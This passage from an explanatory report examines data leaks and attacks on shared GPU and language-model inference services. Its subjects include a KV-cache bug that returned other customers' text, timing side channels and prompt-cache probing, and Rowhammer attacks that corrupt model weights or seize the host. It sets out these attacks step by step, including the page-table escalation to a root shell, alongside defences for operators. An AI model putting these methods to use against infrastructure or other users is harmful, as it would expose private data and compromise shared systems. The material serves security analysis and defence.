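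Cloudflare ran the model on two sets of machines. The first set processed the prompt and computed its KV cache, then sent the cache over the network directly into the memory of the second set, which generated the answer. Cloudflare separates the two jobs because computing speed usually limits the first and memory usually limits the second, so each can run on machines suited to it.

The mismatch was on the first set of machines, which read the prompts. Cloudflare advertises a context window, the longest text the model can handle at once, of 1,048,576 tokens. The cache on these machines had room for only 681,280, about 65% of that. Cloudflare knew this before the launch, but according to Cornelißen it expected SGLang to reject any prompt too long for the cache.

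SGLang marked such prompts as rejected and replaced them with a one-token placeholder. According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), a later check tested whether the request had finished but not whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request went ahead. The first set of machines filled one page of the cache, which was enough for the placeholder, but the second set then read every page reserved for the original prompt. All the other pages still held keys and values from earlier requests.

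A language model processes leftover keys and values in the same way as those of its own prompt. Cloudflare's model therefore answered as if the other customers' text were part of its prompt, and could repeat passages of it. The answer was fluent, and the server returned the status code for success. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d'IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*, also stresses that no error message appeared. Cloudflare's tests before the launch had missed the fault because they checked the status codes and the streaming of the output, but not whether the answers made sense.

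Another SGLang user had reported the bug on 6 July, more than seven weeks before the launch, but described it as a fault that produced garbage. Nobody had yet connected it with a leak of other people's data. On 8 September Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reported the leak to Cloudflare. The next day Cloudflare's engineers reproduced it within 25 minutes and withdrew the model. They brought it back less than six hours later with a larger cache and a patched engine.

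Customers learned little at the time. The public notice of 9 September, preserved in IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026), mentioned only "increased errors" with GLM-5.3. The full account came almost seven weeks later, on the same day as a post by SGLang's developers. Digital Matters points out that Cloudflare does not say in its report whether it contacted the affected customers.

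Cloudflare's new cache on the prompt-reading machines holds about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the context window. The patched SGLang rejects overlong prompts before any data moves between machines, and Cloudflare now compares the cache size with the context window before each launch.

Wiping each page before reuse would also have stopped this leak, since the model would have read zeros and probably written nonsense. But it wouldn't stop a related flaw that SGLang's developers described in October. If a customer cancels a request while the first machine is still sending its cache, the last pieces can arrive after the second machine has given the space to someone else, and so after any wipe. The developers found this flaw in default configurations going back to early 2025, for installations that split the work between machines. Cornelißen describes an optional check in which the second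 machine verifies that the cache it received matches the one the first machine sent. The check is off by default because it requires extra computation.

### Who could read the data, and whether weights leaked

LeftoverLocals requires a malicious tenant to write a special program and run it on the victim's GPU. In the Cloudflare case, ordinary users received other customers' text without trying to. The leak affected 155 responses, all to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens. The number of customers whose text leaked could be larger or smaller than 155, since one response could draw on several earlier requests.

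Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault deliberately, and judged that the affected requests looked like normal use of long prompts. This is only moderately reassuring, because a deliberate attempt could look much the same. At Cloudflare's listed price of $1.40 per million input tokens, a prompt just over the limit costs about 95 cents, so an amateur with $1,000, RAND's lowest category of attacker, could have sent about a thousand of them. The attacker could not have chosen a victim and would have received whatever recent requests had left behind, so the method is better suited to looking for any passwords or business documents than to spying on a particular hospital.

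The two cases also call for different defences. Renting whole GPUs protects the hospital firm from a LeftoverLocals attacker, but not from a fault like Cloudflare's, because its forty hospitals share one inference server. If the firm used the faulty version of SGLang in the same way, one hospital's case notes could turn up in another's discharge letter. A separate copy of the model for each hospital would prevent this, but each copy needs at least two 80 GB GPUs for the weights alone, so the firm would need at least 80 GPUs instead of eight. Wiping cache pages between hospitals would be far cheaper. The firm could also check for leaks by planting distinctive phrases in test prompts from one account and looking for them in the answers to another, including answers to prompts at and beyond the advertised limit.

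The LeftoverLocals demonstration exposed the model's responses, and the Cloudflare leak exposed material from other customers' requests. The Cloudflare leak didn't expose weights, since a KV cache doesn't contain any. GLM-5.3's weights are already openly published.

LeftoverLocals could in principle let an attacker recover fragments of a model's weights, because blocks of weights pass through local memory during matrix multiplication. Rebuilding the model from these fragments would be very hard. If a GPU had 4 MB of local memory and every reading captured 4 MB of new weights, an attacker would need 35,000 readings to collect the hospital firm's 140 GB, and would then have to work out where each fragment belonged.

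Leftover data on a disk could be a bigger danger to weights, because the disk may hold a model's entire file. In September 2026 Cloudflare (2026) described a flaw in Containers, its service for running customers' own programs, that could expose data left on disk by earlier workloads. Researchers at the company Accomplish had found the flaw. A tenant that stores its model encrypted and keeps the key elsewhere leaves nothing useful on the disk for the next customer.

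## Working out a model's design or a user's prompt from shared hardware

A tenant can learn about a neighbour even if the operator wipes all memory between customers. Programs on the same hardware compete for its caches, memory and links, so a tenant can estimate how busy a neighbour's program is from how fast its own runs. Researchers have used such measurements to work out which neural network a neighbour was running and how long its answers were. On a shared language-model service, customers can also use timing to test guesses about someone else's prompt, without running any code of their own.

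### How one program slows another

A GPU's main cache holds copies of recently used data, because fetching them again from the GPU's memory would take longer. The cache is divided into many small sets, and data from a given address can go into only one of them. An attacker can fill a set with its own data, wait, and then measure how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means another program has used the same set and pushed the attacker's data out.

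Attacks on links and memory buses need less preparation. The attacker repeatedly copies a block of data across the link or bus and times each copy, which takes longer while someone else is using it. These timings, together called a trace, rise and fall with the victim's work.

A trace contains very little information about the victim's weights. Multiplying two matrices of a given size normally takes the same number of steps whatever numbers they contain, so the timing depends on a layer's size and hardly at all on its weights. To extract the weights, an attacker would need a covert channel, in which a program on the victim's side signals deliberately, for example by using a link for a 1 and leaving it idle for a 0. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, sent about 70,600 bits per second this way between two GPUs in a rented Google server. At that speed, the hospital firm's weights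 would take six months to leak, and the attacker would first have to plant a program that can read them.

### From a trace to a network's design

A GPU runs a network as a series of short routines, such as a matrix multiplication followed by a step that rescales the results. When a language model generates text for a single user, each multiplication spends most of its time reading weights from memory. If a layer's weights form a square table with *d* rows and *d* columns, at 2 bytes each, and the GPU reads *B* bytes per second, the routine takes about

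*t* ≈ 2*d*² / *B*.

On a GPU that reads 2 terabytes per second, a layer 4,096 numbers wide takes about 17 microseconds, and one twice as wide takes about 67. An attacker who measures 65 microseconds can solve the formula for the width and get about 8,060. Designers favour multiples of large powers of two, so the true width is probably 8,192.

The attacker also has to find out what each routine does. They first run networks of known design on the same type of GPU, record the traces and train a classifier to recognize each type of layer. For example, a convolution, which slides a small filter across an image, does a lot of arithmetic with few weights, while a fully connected layer reads many weights and uses each one only once per input. The attacker then cuts the victim's trace into routines, labels each one with the classifier and estimates its size. Each layer must accept as many numbers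 as the previous layer produces, which rules out some wrong estimates. Even so, a classifier that labels each layer correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, gets every layer of a 50-layer network right only about 36% of the time.

DeepSniffer (Hu et al., 2020) reconstructs networks layer by layer. According to *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023), its attacker has to snoop on the connection between the CPU and the GPU, which an ordinary tenant can't normally do. *EZClone* also says such methods struggle with networks that have unusual layers or connections.

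O'Brien Weiss and colleagues compare the victim with a set of known designs instead of reconstructing its design. If the set includes the victim's design, a correct match gives the attacker all of it. The team recorded 50 profiles of each of the 36 image networks that came with PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks. Their best classifiers identified every test profile correctly, using as few as three measurements, such as the total time spent on convolutions. The method still worked when the victim had been trained on different images from the reference networks. Because it needed only totals for the whole run, hiding the order of the routines would not stop it.

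The attacker in this experiment has much more access than a malicious tenant. They have the victim's model as an executable file and run it under NVIDIA's profiler, which normally requires administrator rights. No other program is using the GPU. These conditions fit a customer who has licensed a copy of a model whose internals are hidden and wants to discover them.

### Counters and time slices

GPUs contain hardware counters that record events such as memory reads, and ordinary users, including tenants, could once read them. In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues used these counters to work out the number of neurons in a small network running on the same GPU, as *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) recounts. NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to privileged users.

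The restriction was part of the GPU driver, which a tenant in a virtual machine often installs. In *Leaky DNN* (2020), Wei and colleagues installed an older version that still allowed access. While one virtual machine trained three networks, including the image classifier VGG16, they inferred design settings of those networks from another virtual machine on the same GPU. An operator therefore can't rely on a restriction in software that its tenants control.

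Kim and colleagues exploit the scheduler's limit on the length of each turn in time slicing. Their attack doesn't need counters or even much contention. The attacker runs an empty loop that takes slightly longer than one turn, so the GPU has to interrupt it and let the victim run. For example, if the limit is 10 milliseconds and a loop that takes 12 when it runs alone now takes 17, the victim's turn lasted about 5. The attacker repeats this thousands of times to record the lengths of the victim's turns, which depend on the network the victim is training.

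The researchers tried this on three GeForce cards with 20 image networks. They report an average F1 score of 94.4%, compared with about 5% for random guessing. The F1 score is a measure of accuracy that penalises both false identifications and missed ones. With other programs running in the background, the score fell to about 86%, and to 50% in the worst case, when the amount of background work had changed since the attacker recorded the reference traces. Kim and colleagues reply that an attacker can use a standard tool to check how busy the GPU is and adapt.

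Giving programs turns of equal length would hide the pattern, but the GPU would sit idle whenever a program finished early. NVIDIA told the researchers that such leaks are hard to eliminate entirely without greatly reducing speed. It recommended that customers with very sensitive data use partitions or its confidential mode to keep untrusted programs off the same GPU, although encrypting memory does not alone hide timing.

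### Leaks between GPUs over NVLink

Giving each tenant a separate GPU stops tenants from competing for caches and processors, but NVLink may still connect the GPUs. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) described cache attacks from one GPU on another and proposed partitioning shared hardware as a defence. Zhang and colleagues later measured traffic on the link itself.

In the main experiment, the attacker and the victim used different GPUs inside the same virtual machine, an unusual setting for a public cloud, where two customers should never share one. The victim ran one of 18 programs, of which ten trained neural networks and eight simulated molecules. When the victim used two GPUs on a Google server, timing alone identified the program with an F1 score of 96.8%. With eight GPUs, the number the hospital firm rents, the score dropped to 73.4%.

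The team also tested the attack across virtual machines, by renting a Google server with four GPUs and creating two virtual machines on it with two GPUs each. The virtual machines exchanged no data, but the NVLink counters in one still reflected traffic in the other. The attacker could use these counters to tell which of 50 animated characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of 88.6%. As in *Leaky DNN*, the attacker had to install an old driver to read the counters, which Zhang and colleagues point out the major clouds let customers do.

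This is good evidence that the hardware leaks, but the researchers arranged the virtual machines themselves. The experiment doesn't show that Google would connect two customers' GPUs in this way, and NVIDIA says that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The experiment also used P100 and V100 GPUs, which are several generations old.

### Leaks between partitions of one GPU

Partitions should stop most of these attacks, but Gu, Levine and colleagues found in *Behind Bars* (2026) that one partition can still affect the timing of another on NVIDIA's H100 and H200. The cause is the memory barrier, an instruction that makes a processor finish earlier memory operations before it begins later ones. Starting a routine on these GPUs triggers barriers, which slow certain memory reads in the other partitions by less than 1%. A small language model can start 19,000 routines in a single answer, so an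 attacker who keeps timing their own reads gets a detailed record of the victim's activity.

The attacker distinguished 20 language models with an F1 score of 94.3% and could also estimate the length of an answer. A model runs a few long routines while reading a prompt and many short ones while generating an answer, so the trace shows when the answer begins and ends. Each token takes about the same time to generate, so dividing the answer's duration by that time gives the number of tokens. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the attacker got the exact number 97.4% of the time.

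These length figures assume the victim handles one request at a time. On a busy server the answers overlap, and the attacker may see several lengths without knowing which prompt each belongs to. Gu and colleagues argue that operators mostly use partitions for light workloads, where single requests are common. That is plausible, but it also means the attack mainly concerns small models. The hospital firm's 140 GB of weights, for example, would not fit in a partition of an 80 GB GPU.

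The attack doesn't work on the older A100, where starting a routine triggers no barriers. NVIDIA told the researchers that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate partitions better, which weakens the signal.

On the GH200, Nazaraliyev and colleagues found a second leak besides the shared pool of counters. When the shared driver is busy with the victim's program, it takes longer to move the attacker's data to the GPU. By timing these delays, the team identified 20 language models, none larger than about 3 billion parameters, with 94% accuracy. The leak also affects tenants who leave the GPU idle, because memory operations on the CPU can delay the driver too.

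In their most realistic test, they trained the classifier on traces from a research server and tried it on a server rented from the cloud company Lambda, with a different driver version. Accuracy fell to 72%, still far better than chance. Most laboratory attacks are not tested on a second machine, although a real attacker can seldom record reference traces on the victim's own. However, the classifier relied on the burst of activity while a model loads. An inference server may load its model once and then run for weeks, so the attacker would have to be recording when it loads.

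Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest giving each partition its own counters and isolating the driver's work for different tenants. Virtual GPUs already have separate drivers, but they leak in other ways. In 2026 Jin, Guo and Zhang used a virtual GPU's cache of address translations to spy on one virtual machine from another, though they tested this on a game and websites. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also cite MIGraine, a 2026 attack that uses page faults, the interruptions that occur when a program needs data not yet in place. It works even between partitions that belong to separate virtual GPUs. *Veiled Pathways*, a 2024 paper by Miao and colleagues, describes more channels between partitions through parts of the GPU outside its processors. Researchers will probably find more of these leaks, because partitions always share some hardware or software.

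### Getting placed beside the victim

All these attacks require the attacker to be on the victim's server, and usually on the same GPU. The experiments on neural networks started with the attacker and victim already sharing hardware. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by citing earlier research, including successful attempts to reach a victim's machine on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' containers. Their defense is reasonable for services that pack many small containers onto each machine, but a GPU server has room for far fewer customers, and an operator may reserve the whole server for one.

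Suppose an operator has 1,000 partitioned GPUs and assigns customers to them at random. An attacker who rents partitions on 100 of these GPUs has a 10% chance of sharing the victim's. If the attacker gives them up and rents again, with a new random assignment each time, the chance of having shared the victim's GPU at least once reaches about 90% after 22 rounds. A criminal group could afford this, but the pattern of rentals might attract the operator's attention.

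The attacker must also recognise the victim. If the victim is a public chatbot, the attacker could send it requests and check whether the trace changes at the same moments. The hospital firm accepts requests only from its forty hospitals, so an outsider would have to look for a typical pattern of use.

### What a stolen design is worth

The hospital firm would lose little if an attacker identified its network, because the base model is public. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the layers' sizes, so the trace would reveal only which base model the firm chose.

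Attacks are most accurate at identifying known designs, but a secret design is more valuable and harder to identify. Classifiers that choose from 20 or 36 known designs can't identify one that is missing from their list, and they will pick a wrong one if they have no "none of these" option. An attacker who wants a laboratory's unpublished architecture has to reconstruct it layer by layer.

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues point out that many methods for copying a model's weights through repeated queries assume that the attacker already knows the architecture, which makes identifying it a useful first step. Gu and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the model can choose inputs that exploit its weaknesses. They add that some services send different kinds of question to different models, so the choice of model may reveal something about the question. An attacker can also guess at the task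 from the lengths of prompts and answers, since a long input with a short output is typical of a summary. At a hospital, an attacker might guess from a long record that a patient has a complicated illness, but wouldn't know which patient.

Kim and colleagues say they aimed to expose a neglected source of leakage, and they don't present their attack as more powerful than earlier ones. Nazaraliyev and colleagues expect finer measurements to follow, because a shared counter on the GH200 could reveal, to within 5%, how often a victim had accessed a region of memory. Cryptographic keys have leaked through similarly indirect measurements, but for language models the studies have so far recovered only identities and lengths.

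### Testing guesses about another customer's prompt

Prompt caching can expose the text of a user's prompt to an attacker who has only an account with the same service. Many prompts begin with the same instructions. To avoid processing them again, an inference server can keep their KV cache and reuse it for any new prompt that starts with the same tokens. The match has to begin at the first token because a token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it.

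Reusing cached tokens makes the answer start sooner. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to read 1,000 tokens. Eight GPUs that together perform 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second take about 47 milliseconds to do this. If 10,000 tokens are already in the cache, the first word appears almost half a second earlier.

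An attacker can use this delay to check a guess. Suppose a hospital's prompts begin with a patient's name and continue with 2,000 tokens of standard instructions. The attacker sends the same instructions with a guessed name in front. If the hospital has recently sent a prompt about that patient, the answer starts about 90 milliseconds sooner. With a list of 500 local residents, the attacker could check which are in hospital.

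The time saved by a correct guess depends heavily on the order of the prompt. If the standard instructions come before the name, they are in the cache whatever the name is, and a correct guess saves only the few tokens of the name, or less than a millisecond. Free text is also much harder to recover, because the attacker has to guess a long passage exactly before the time saved becomes noticeable. Each attempt also puts the guessed prompt into the cache, so repeating it will be fast even if the guess was wrong. Until the server discards the entry, the attacker gets only one clean measurement per guess, and network delays may add noise to it.

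Some commercial services have shared caches between customers. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) reports tests of 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers sent a prompt twice and checked whether the second response was faster, as it would be if the prompt were cached. They also tested whether caches were separate for each user or organisation, or shared among all customers. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers.

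The researchers informed the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or describing their policy in the documentation. The audit is stronger evidence than most of the GPU experiments because it tested live services with only an ordinary customer's access. It established that the leak existed, but that falls far short of recovering a stranger's prompt.

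Separate caches for each organisation solve the problem only if the provider can tell its customers apart. Some customers use a gateway, a company that passes requests on to many model providers. If the gateway sends all its customers' requests under its own account, the provider may treat them as one organisation and let them share a cache. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) examines whether the gateway OpenRouter undoes the providers' isolation in this way.

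The hospital firm is in a similar position, since its forty hospitals share one server. It could start each hospital's prompts with a different secret random string, so that no prompt from one hospital matches another's. The server would then store the standard instructions forty times. At 2,000 tokens and 327,680 bytes per token, the copies would take up about 26 GB of the 500 GB that the weights leave free.

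## Rowhammer on GPUs: a tenant who alters memory and takes over the host

A Rowhammer attack changes a neighbour's data, while a side channel only reveals something about the neighbour. The attacking tenant reads parts of the memory so often that bits flip in nearby parts belonging to someone else. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used Rowhammer to ruin image classifiers on an NVIDIA workstation card. Within a year, they and two other teams had used it to read other programs' memory and take control of the host.

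### How reading memory can change it

A GPU's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the GPU must refresh every cell, typically at least every 32 milliseconds. The cells sit in rows, and thousands of rows form a bank. To read a cell, the chip activates its whole row, which means copying the row into a buffer. Each activation slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their cells leak faster. If a program activates a row often enough before the next refresh, some bits in the neighbouring rows flip.

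Newer memory is more sensitive because its cells are smaller and closer together. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites measurements in which the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from about 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. A bank needs about 45 nanoseconds between activations, so a program can perform roughly 700,000 in 32 milliseconds.

Chip makers responded with a defence called target row refresh. The memory chip tracks rows that programs activate unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can only track a few rows at a time, so attackers also activate many decoy rows to keep it from tracking the rows next to the data they want to alter. But each decoy leaves fewer activations for those rows. If an attacker divides 700,000 activations equally among 50 rows, each row gets 14,000, which may be barely enough to flip a bit.

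Error-correcting memory (ECC) is a separate protection that stores check bits along with the data. The usual scheme can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. It works because any two valid combinations of data and check bits differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the block is one bit away from the original and at least three from any other valid combination, so the hardware can restore the original. After two flips, the block may be equally close to several valid combinations, so the hardware can only report an error. After three flips, the block may be one bit away from a wrong combination, in which case the hardware flips that fourth bit and records a successful repair.

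NVIDIA does not publish the details of its ECC scheme. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer from experiments on a workstation card that each 16-byte block has one byte of check bits. ECC therefore takes up about 6% of the memory, and it can slow programs by up to 10%, so some owners leave it off.

### GPUHammer: one flipped bit in a weight

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, meaning one with its own memory. The attack targeted an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some clouds rent out. The card has 48 GB of GDDR6, a type of memory common in gaming and workstation cards.

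GPUs had seemed hard to attack this way because NVIDIA does not reveal which addresses share a bank, and each read takes about four times as long as on a CPU. The team worked out which addresses share a bank by timing pairs of reads, since switching between two rows of one bank causes a delay. They made up for the slow reads by running many threads in parallel. Hammering four banks produced only 8 bit flips.

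A single flip can still ruin a network if it hits the right bit of a weight. A common 16-bit format stores a number as a sign *s*, a five-bit exponent *E* and a ten-bit fraction *f*, which usually represent

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024).

A weight of 0.02 is stored with an exponent of 9, or 01001 in binary. Changing the top bit to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which makes the weight 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as large, or about 1,311. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would change the original weight by only about 0.000015. When the network multiplies its data by the enlarged weight, the result outweighs everything else in the calculation.

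The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2, which includes nearly all weights, so an attacker needs to flip it from 0 to 1. Such flips seem to be common on this type of card, since Hu and colleagues later found that 347 of the 379 flips in one test were from 0 to 1.

Lin and colleagues reduced the accuracy of five well-known image networks by between 56% and 80% with a single bit flip. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) give the example on their project page of a network whose accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 labels.

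Many language models use another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.02 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to about 7 × 10³⁶. This would probably make the hospital firm's model produce gibberish, which a doctor would notice more easily than one wrong dose. Unlike an error from a voltage fault, the altered weight would stay in memory until the firm reloaded the model.

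The attacker in *GPUHammer* needs only an ordinary user's right to run programs on the GPU. They search their own memory for cells that flip and release that memory when the victim is loading a model, so that the victim's weights end up in those cells. The attacker can't choose which weight is affected. If a flip is equally likely to hit any bit of a 16-bit weight, it hits the top exponent bit one time in 16.

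The attack also requires the attacker's and the victim's data to share a memory bank, which can happen when two customers take turns on one GPU. It also assumes that ECC is off, which is realistic for some clouds. According to Lin and colleagues, AWS and Google Cloud let customers' virtual machines switch ECC off. The group later found two cloud providers that rented workstation cards with ECC off by default.

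### From GPU page tables to the host

A GPU program uses virtual addresses, and the GPU looks up the matching physical addresses in page tables. The driver gives each program separate tables, so one program normally has no address that leads to another's data. On NVIDIA GPUs these tables are in the GPU's own memory, where Rowhammer can change them.

Until 2026, researchers had used Rowhammer on GPUs only to make models less accurate or to jailbreak language models, which means getting them to ignore their safety training. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used it to gain access to all of the GPU's memory. Their attack has three steps:

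1. The attacker gets the driver to put one of the attacker's own page tables on a weak cell.
2. The attacker hammers the rows beside it until a bit flips in one of the physical addresses. If the bit worth 2³⁰ changes from 0 to 1, for example, the address moves up by exactly 1 GB. The attacker repeats these two steps until the changed address leads to memory that the attacker already holds.
3. The attacker frees that memory, and the driver puts another of the attacker's page tables there. The attacker's program can now edit this table like ordinary data and give itself access to any page in the GPU.

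The hardest part is controlling where the driver puts the tables. It normally keeps them in a 2 MB region far from users' data, and opens a new region among that data only when the old one is full. A region holds 131,072 entries of 16 bytes, and each entry usually covers a 2 MB page of data. Filling a region with entries for pages of that size would therefore take 256 GB of memory, more than five times what the card has. The team made the driver use much smaller pages, which reduced this to 1 GB.

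They also used a timing side channel to detect when the driver opened a new region. When the GPU's memory is almost full, opening another region forces the driver to move some data to the host, which causes a measurable delay.

With access to all of the GPU's memory, Lin and colleagues stole secret keys from a program that used NVIDIA's cryptography library and took turns on the GPU with their own program. They also extracted a language model's weights. This attack is worse for the hospital firm than GPUHammer, which can damage its model, because the attacker could copy the model and any patient records in the GPU's memory.

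The team also changed one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, while it was in the GPU's memory. This reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80% to 0%. Altering the library is harder to detect than altering the weights, because the weights still match a clean copy. The altered library can also affect every model that uses it.

Each GPU page-table entry has a field that determines whether its address refers to the GPU's memory or the host's. An attacker who changes this field can make the GPU read and write the host's memory. The IOMMU normally limits this access, but if it is off, the attacker can access all of the host's memory.

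GPUBreach gets around the IOMMU by attacking the GPU driver, which runs on the CPU with the operating system's full privileges. The driver keeps some of its records in memory that the GPU is allowed to change, and it trusts their contents. The attack alters these records so that the driver writes to memory it should not modify, and eventually obtains a root shell, a command line with complete control of the system. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, told The Hacker News (2026) that this step exploits "memory-safety bugs in the NVIDIA driver". NVIDIA could fix such bugs with a software update, but the bit flips come from the memory chips.

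A tenant in a container could therefore become the hostile guest that *Lightning* assumes, through a container escape that begins in hardware.

### What GDDRHammer and GeForge achieved

Two other teams independently developed similar attacks. Hu and colleagues hammered the rows on both sides of the victim's row, in several banks at once. These rows were hard to find because the order of the addresses doesn't match the physical order of the rows. They averaged 1,032 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 44 with the GPUHammer method on the same cards.

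An attacker needs many bit flips because few of them can be used to change page tables. The flip has to be in the right part of an address, and the driver never puts page tables in the same 2 MB block as the user data that the attacker hammers. Hu and colleagues could use only 9.2% of the flips they found. At that rate, the 8 flips from the first GPUHammer experiment would include less than one useful flip on average.

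In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues changed a page directory, the level above the page tables. Each directory entry gives the location of a page table, and the team redirected an entry to a fake table they had written. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a popular gaming card, and 202 on the workstation card.

| Attack | Memory the attacker could read and change | Root shell shown | IOMMU during the attack on the host |
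|---|---|---|---|
| GPUBreach | All GPU memory and part of the host's, then full control | Yes | On |
| GDDRHammer | All GPU and host memory | No | Off |
| GeForge | All GPU and host memory | Yes | Off |

Accounts differ on whether GDDRHammer gained root. Lin and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison of the attacks, say it demonstrated "privilege escalation". The experiment by Hu and colleagues ended one step earlier, with their program reading and overwriting a secret that another program kept in the host's memory. Their program could do the same anywhere else in that memory. The attack took an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials, not counting the earlier search for usable bit flips. To simplify the test, they had the victim program print the address of its secret.

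Hu and colleagues state that an attacker with this access could gain root. They are almost certainly right, since the attacker could overwrite the operating system's record of a program's privileges. But the video on *GPU Memory Exploits*, a website the two teams share, shows a root shell obtained with GeForge. Whether the attacker gains root hardly matters to other tenants, because an attacker who can read and change all of the host's memory can already steal their data.

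### GPUThor: enough flips to get past error correction

The Toronto group's next attack, GPUThor, became public after its embargo ended in August 2026. It produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards from NVIDIA's 2020 Ampere generation. These figures are estimates from four memory banks per card, with ECC off. The best attack on CPU memory had reached about 550,000.

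Earlier GPU attacks activated the rows beside the victim about as often as the decoys. Attackers on CPUs had learned to activate those rows more often, but their method didn't work on GPUs, which merge repeated requests for the same row into one activation. Lin and colleagues avoided this merging by distributing the requests among groups of threads. They also found that the refresh defence acts much less often than earlier researchers had assumed. Using both findings, they activated the most important row more than six times as often as GPUHammer had.

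The additional flips also make an attack much faster. On the A6000, taking over the GPU's page tables took almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method, nearly all of it spent looking for a usable flip. With GPUThor it took about a minute.

ECC becomes weaker as flips become more common, because it fails when two or more fall in the same block. If *n* flips land at random among *B* blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about

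*n*² / (2*B*).

On the A5000, the most vulnerable card, the team found 94,389 flips in 256 MB of memory, which contains about 16.8 million 16-byte blocks. The formula predicts about 265 double flips, and the team counted 306, plus two triple flips. GPUHammer's method produced 658 flips on this card, for which the formula predicts about 0.01 double flips. With 143 times as many flips, double flips thus become about 20,000 times as common.

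All four cards had double flips, but the team attacked only one of them, the A6000, with ECC turned on. The other three were in a cloud whose operator did not let customers enable it. On the A6000, GPUThor caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one triple flip that ECC wrongly "repaired" without stopping the program.

A detected error stops every program on the card and forces a reset. The team caused about one an hour and estimates that such an attack would put a cloud GPU out of service about 23% of the time. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can limit the damage to the program in which the error occurs.

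Detected errors can also use up the card's spare memory rows. After each error, the GPU replaces the faulty row with one of the eight spares in its bank. One bank on the A6000 ran out within 18 hours, which qualified the card for replacement under NVIDIA's policy. Lin and colleagues warn that owners could abuse this to obtain new cards. A malicious tenant might also use up the spares on an operator's card, even if no other customer was using it.

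With ECC enabled, the team gained root only on the A6000 and only under two sets of conditions, a narrower result than some reports suggest. The triple flip gave them root with the IOMMU enabled, because the program kept running and they could continue with the GPUBreach method.

An attacker could also exploit the detected errors, because the GPU kept running programs for about 10 milliseconds after each one. In less than a millisecond, a program could use the corrupted page table to overwrite the operating system's record of the program's privileges. This works only with the IOMMU off, and the team assumed that the attacker had already found the record's address by other means. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable positions.

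Finding suitable cells without triggering an error took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. A tenant who rents the same card for a week would have enough time. Still, the evidence for root access with both protections on comes from a single triple flip on one card. The A5000 would probably offer more opportunities, since a test of only about 1% of its memory found two triple flips.

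### Which rented GPUs are at risk

The cards in these attacks all use GDDR6 memory. The hospital firm's 80 GB GPUs would have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as do the data-centre GPUs that run most large models. No one has yet demonstrated such an attack on GPUs with HBM. *GPU Memory Exploits* lists the A100 and H100 as currently unaffected, and suggests that error correction inside their memory chips hides single bit flips.

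Not all GDDR6 cards are vulnerable either. Hu and colleagues found bit flips on 16 of 17 Ampere A6000s, but on none of eight cards from the newer Ada generation. Lin and colleagues found none on three data-centre cards with GDDR6 (the A10, L4 and L40) or on the A30, which has HBM.

These negative results are only moderately reassuring. Lin and colleagues tested just 1 GB of memory on each of the other cards, using attack patterns they had developed for the vulnerable ones. A different refresh defence may require different patterns. HBM can also suffer from Rowhammer, since researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips on a test bench after about 20,000 activations. GDDR6 gives another reason for caution, because ECC seemed sufficient there until the number of flips rose.

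A customer can steal a neighbour's weights directly from GPU memory only if both have data on the same GPU. Lin and colleagues point to tools from NVIDIA and Google that allow time slicing, but it is unclear how often clouds use them to put different customers on one GPU. Such sharing is probably uncommon for large models, which fill whole GPUs.

A tenant can attack the host without sharing a GPU with anyone. If a tenant rents a whole GPU but runs programs in a container, taking over the host's driver gives the tenant control of the host and everyone else's containers. In a virtual machine with its own GPU and driver, the same attack would only give the tenant root in a machine where they probably already have it, and a properly configured IOMMU would stop the GPU from accessing other customers' memory. Lin and colleagues mainly studied containers and GPUs connected directly to the host,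 and did not study virtual GPUs or partitions.

An operator that rents out vulnerable cards should therefore separate customers with virtual machines and keep the IOMMU on. The IOMMU alone would not stop GPUBreach run from a container.

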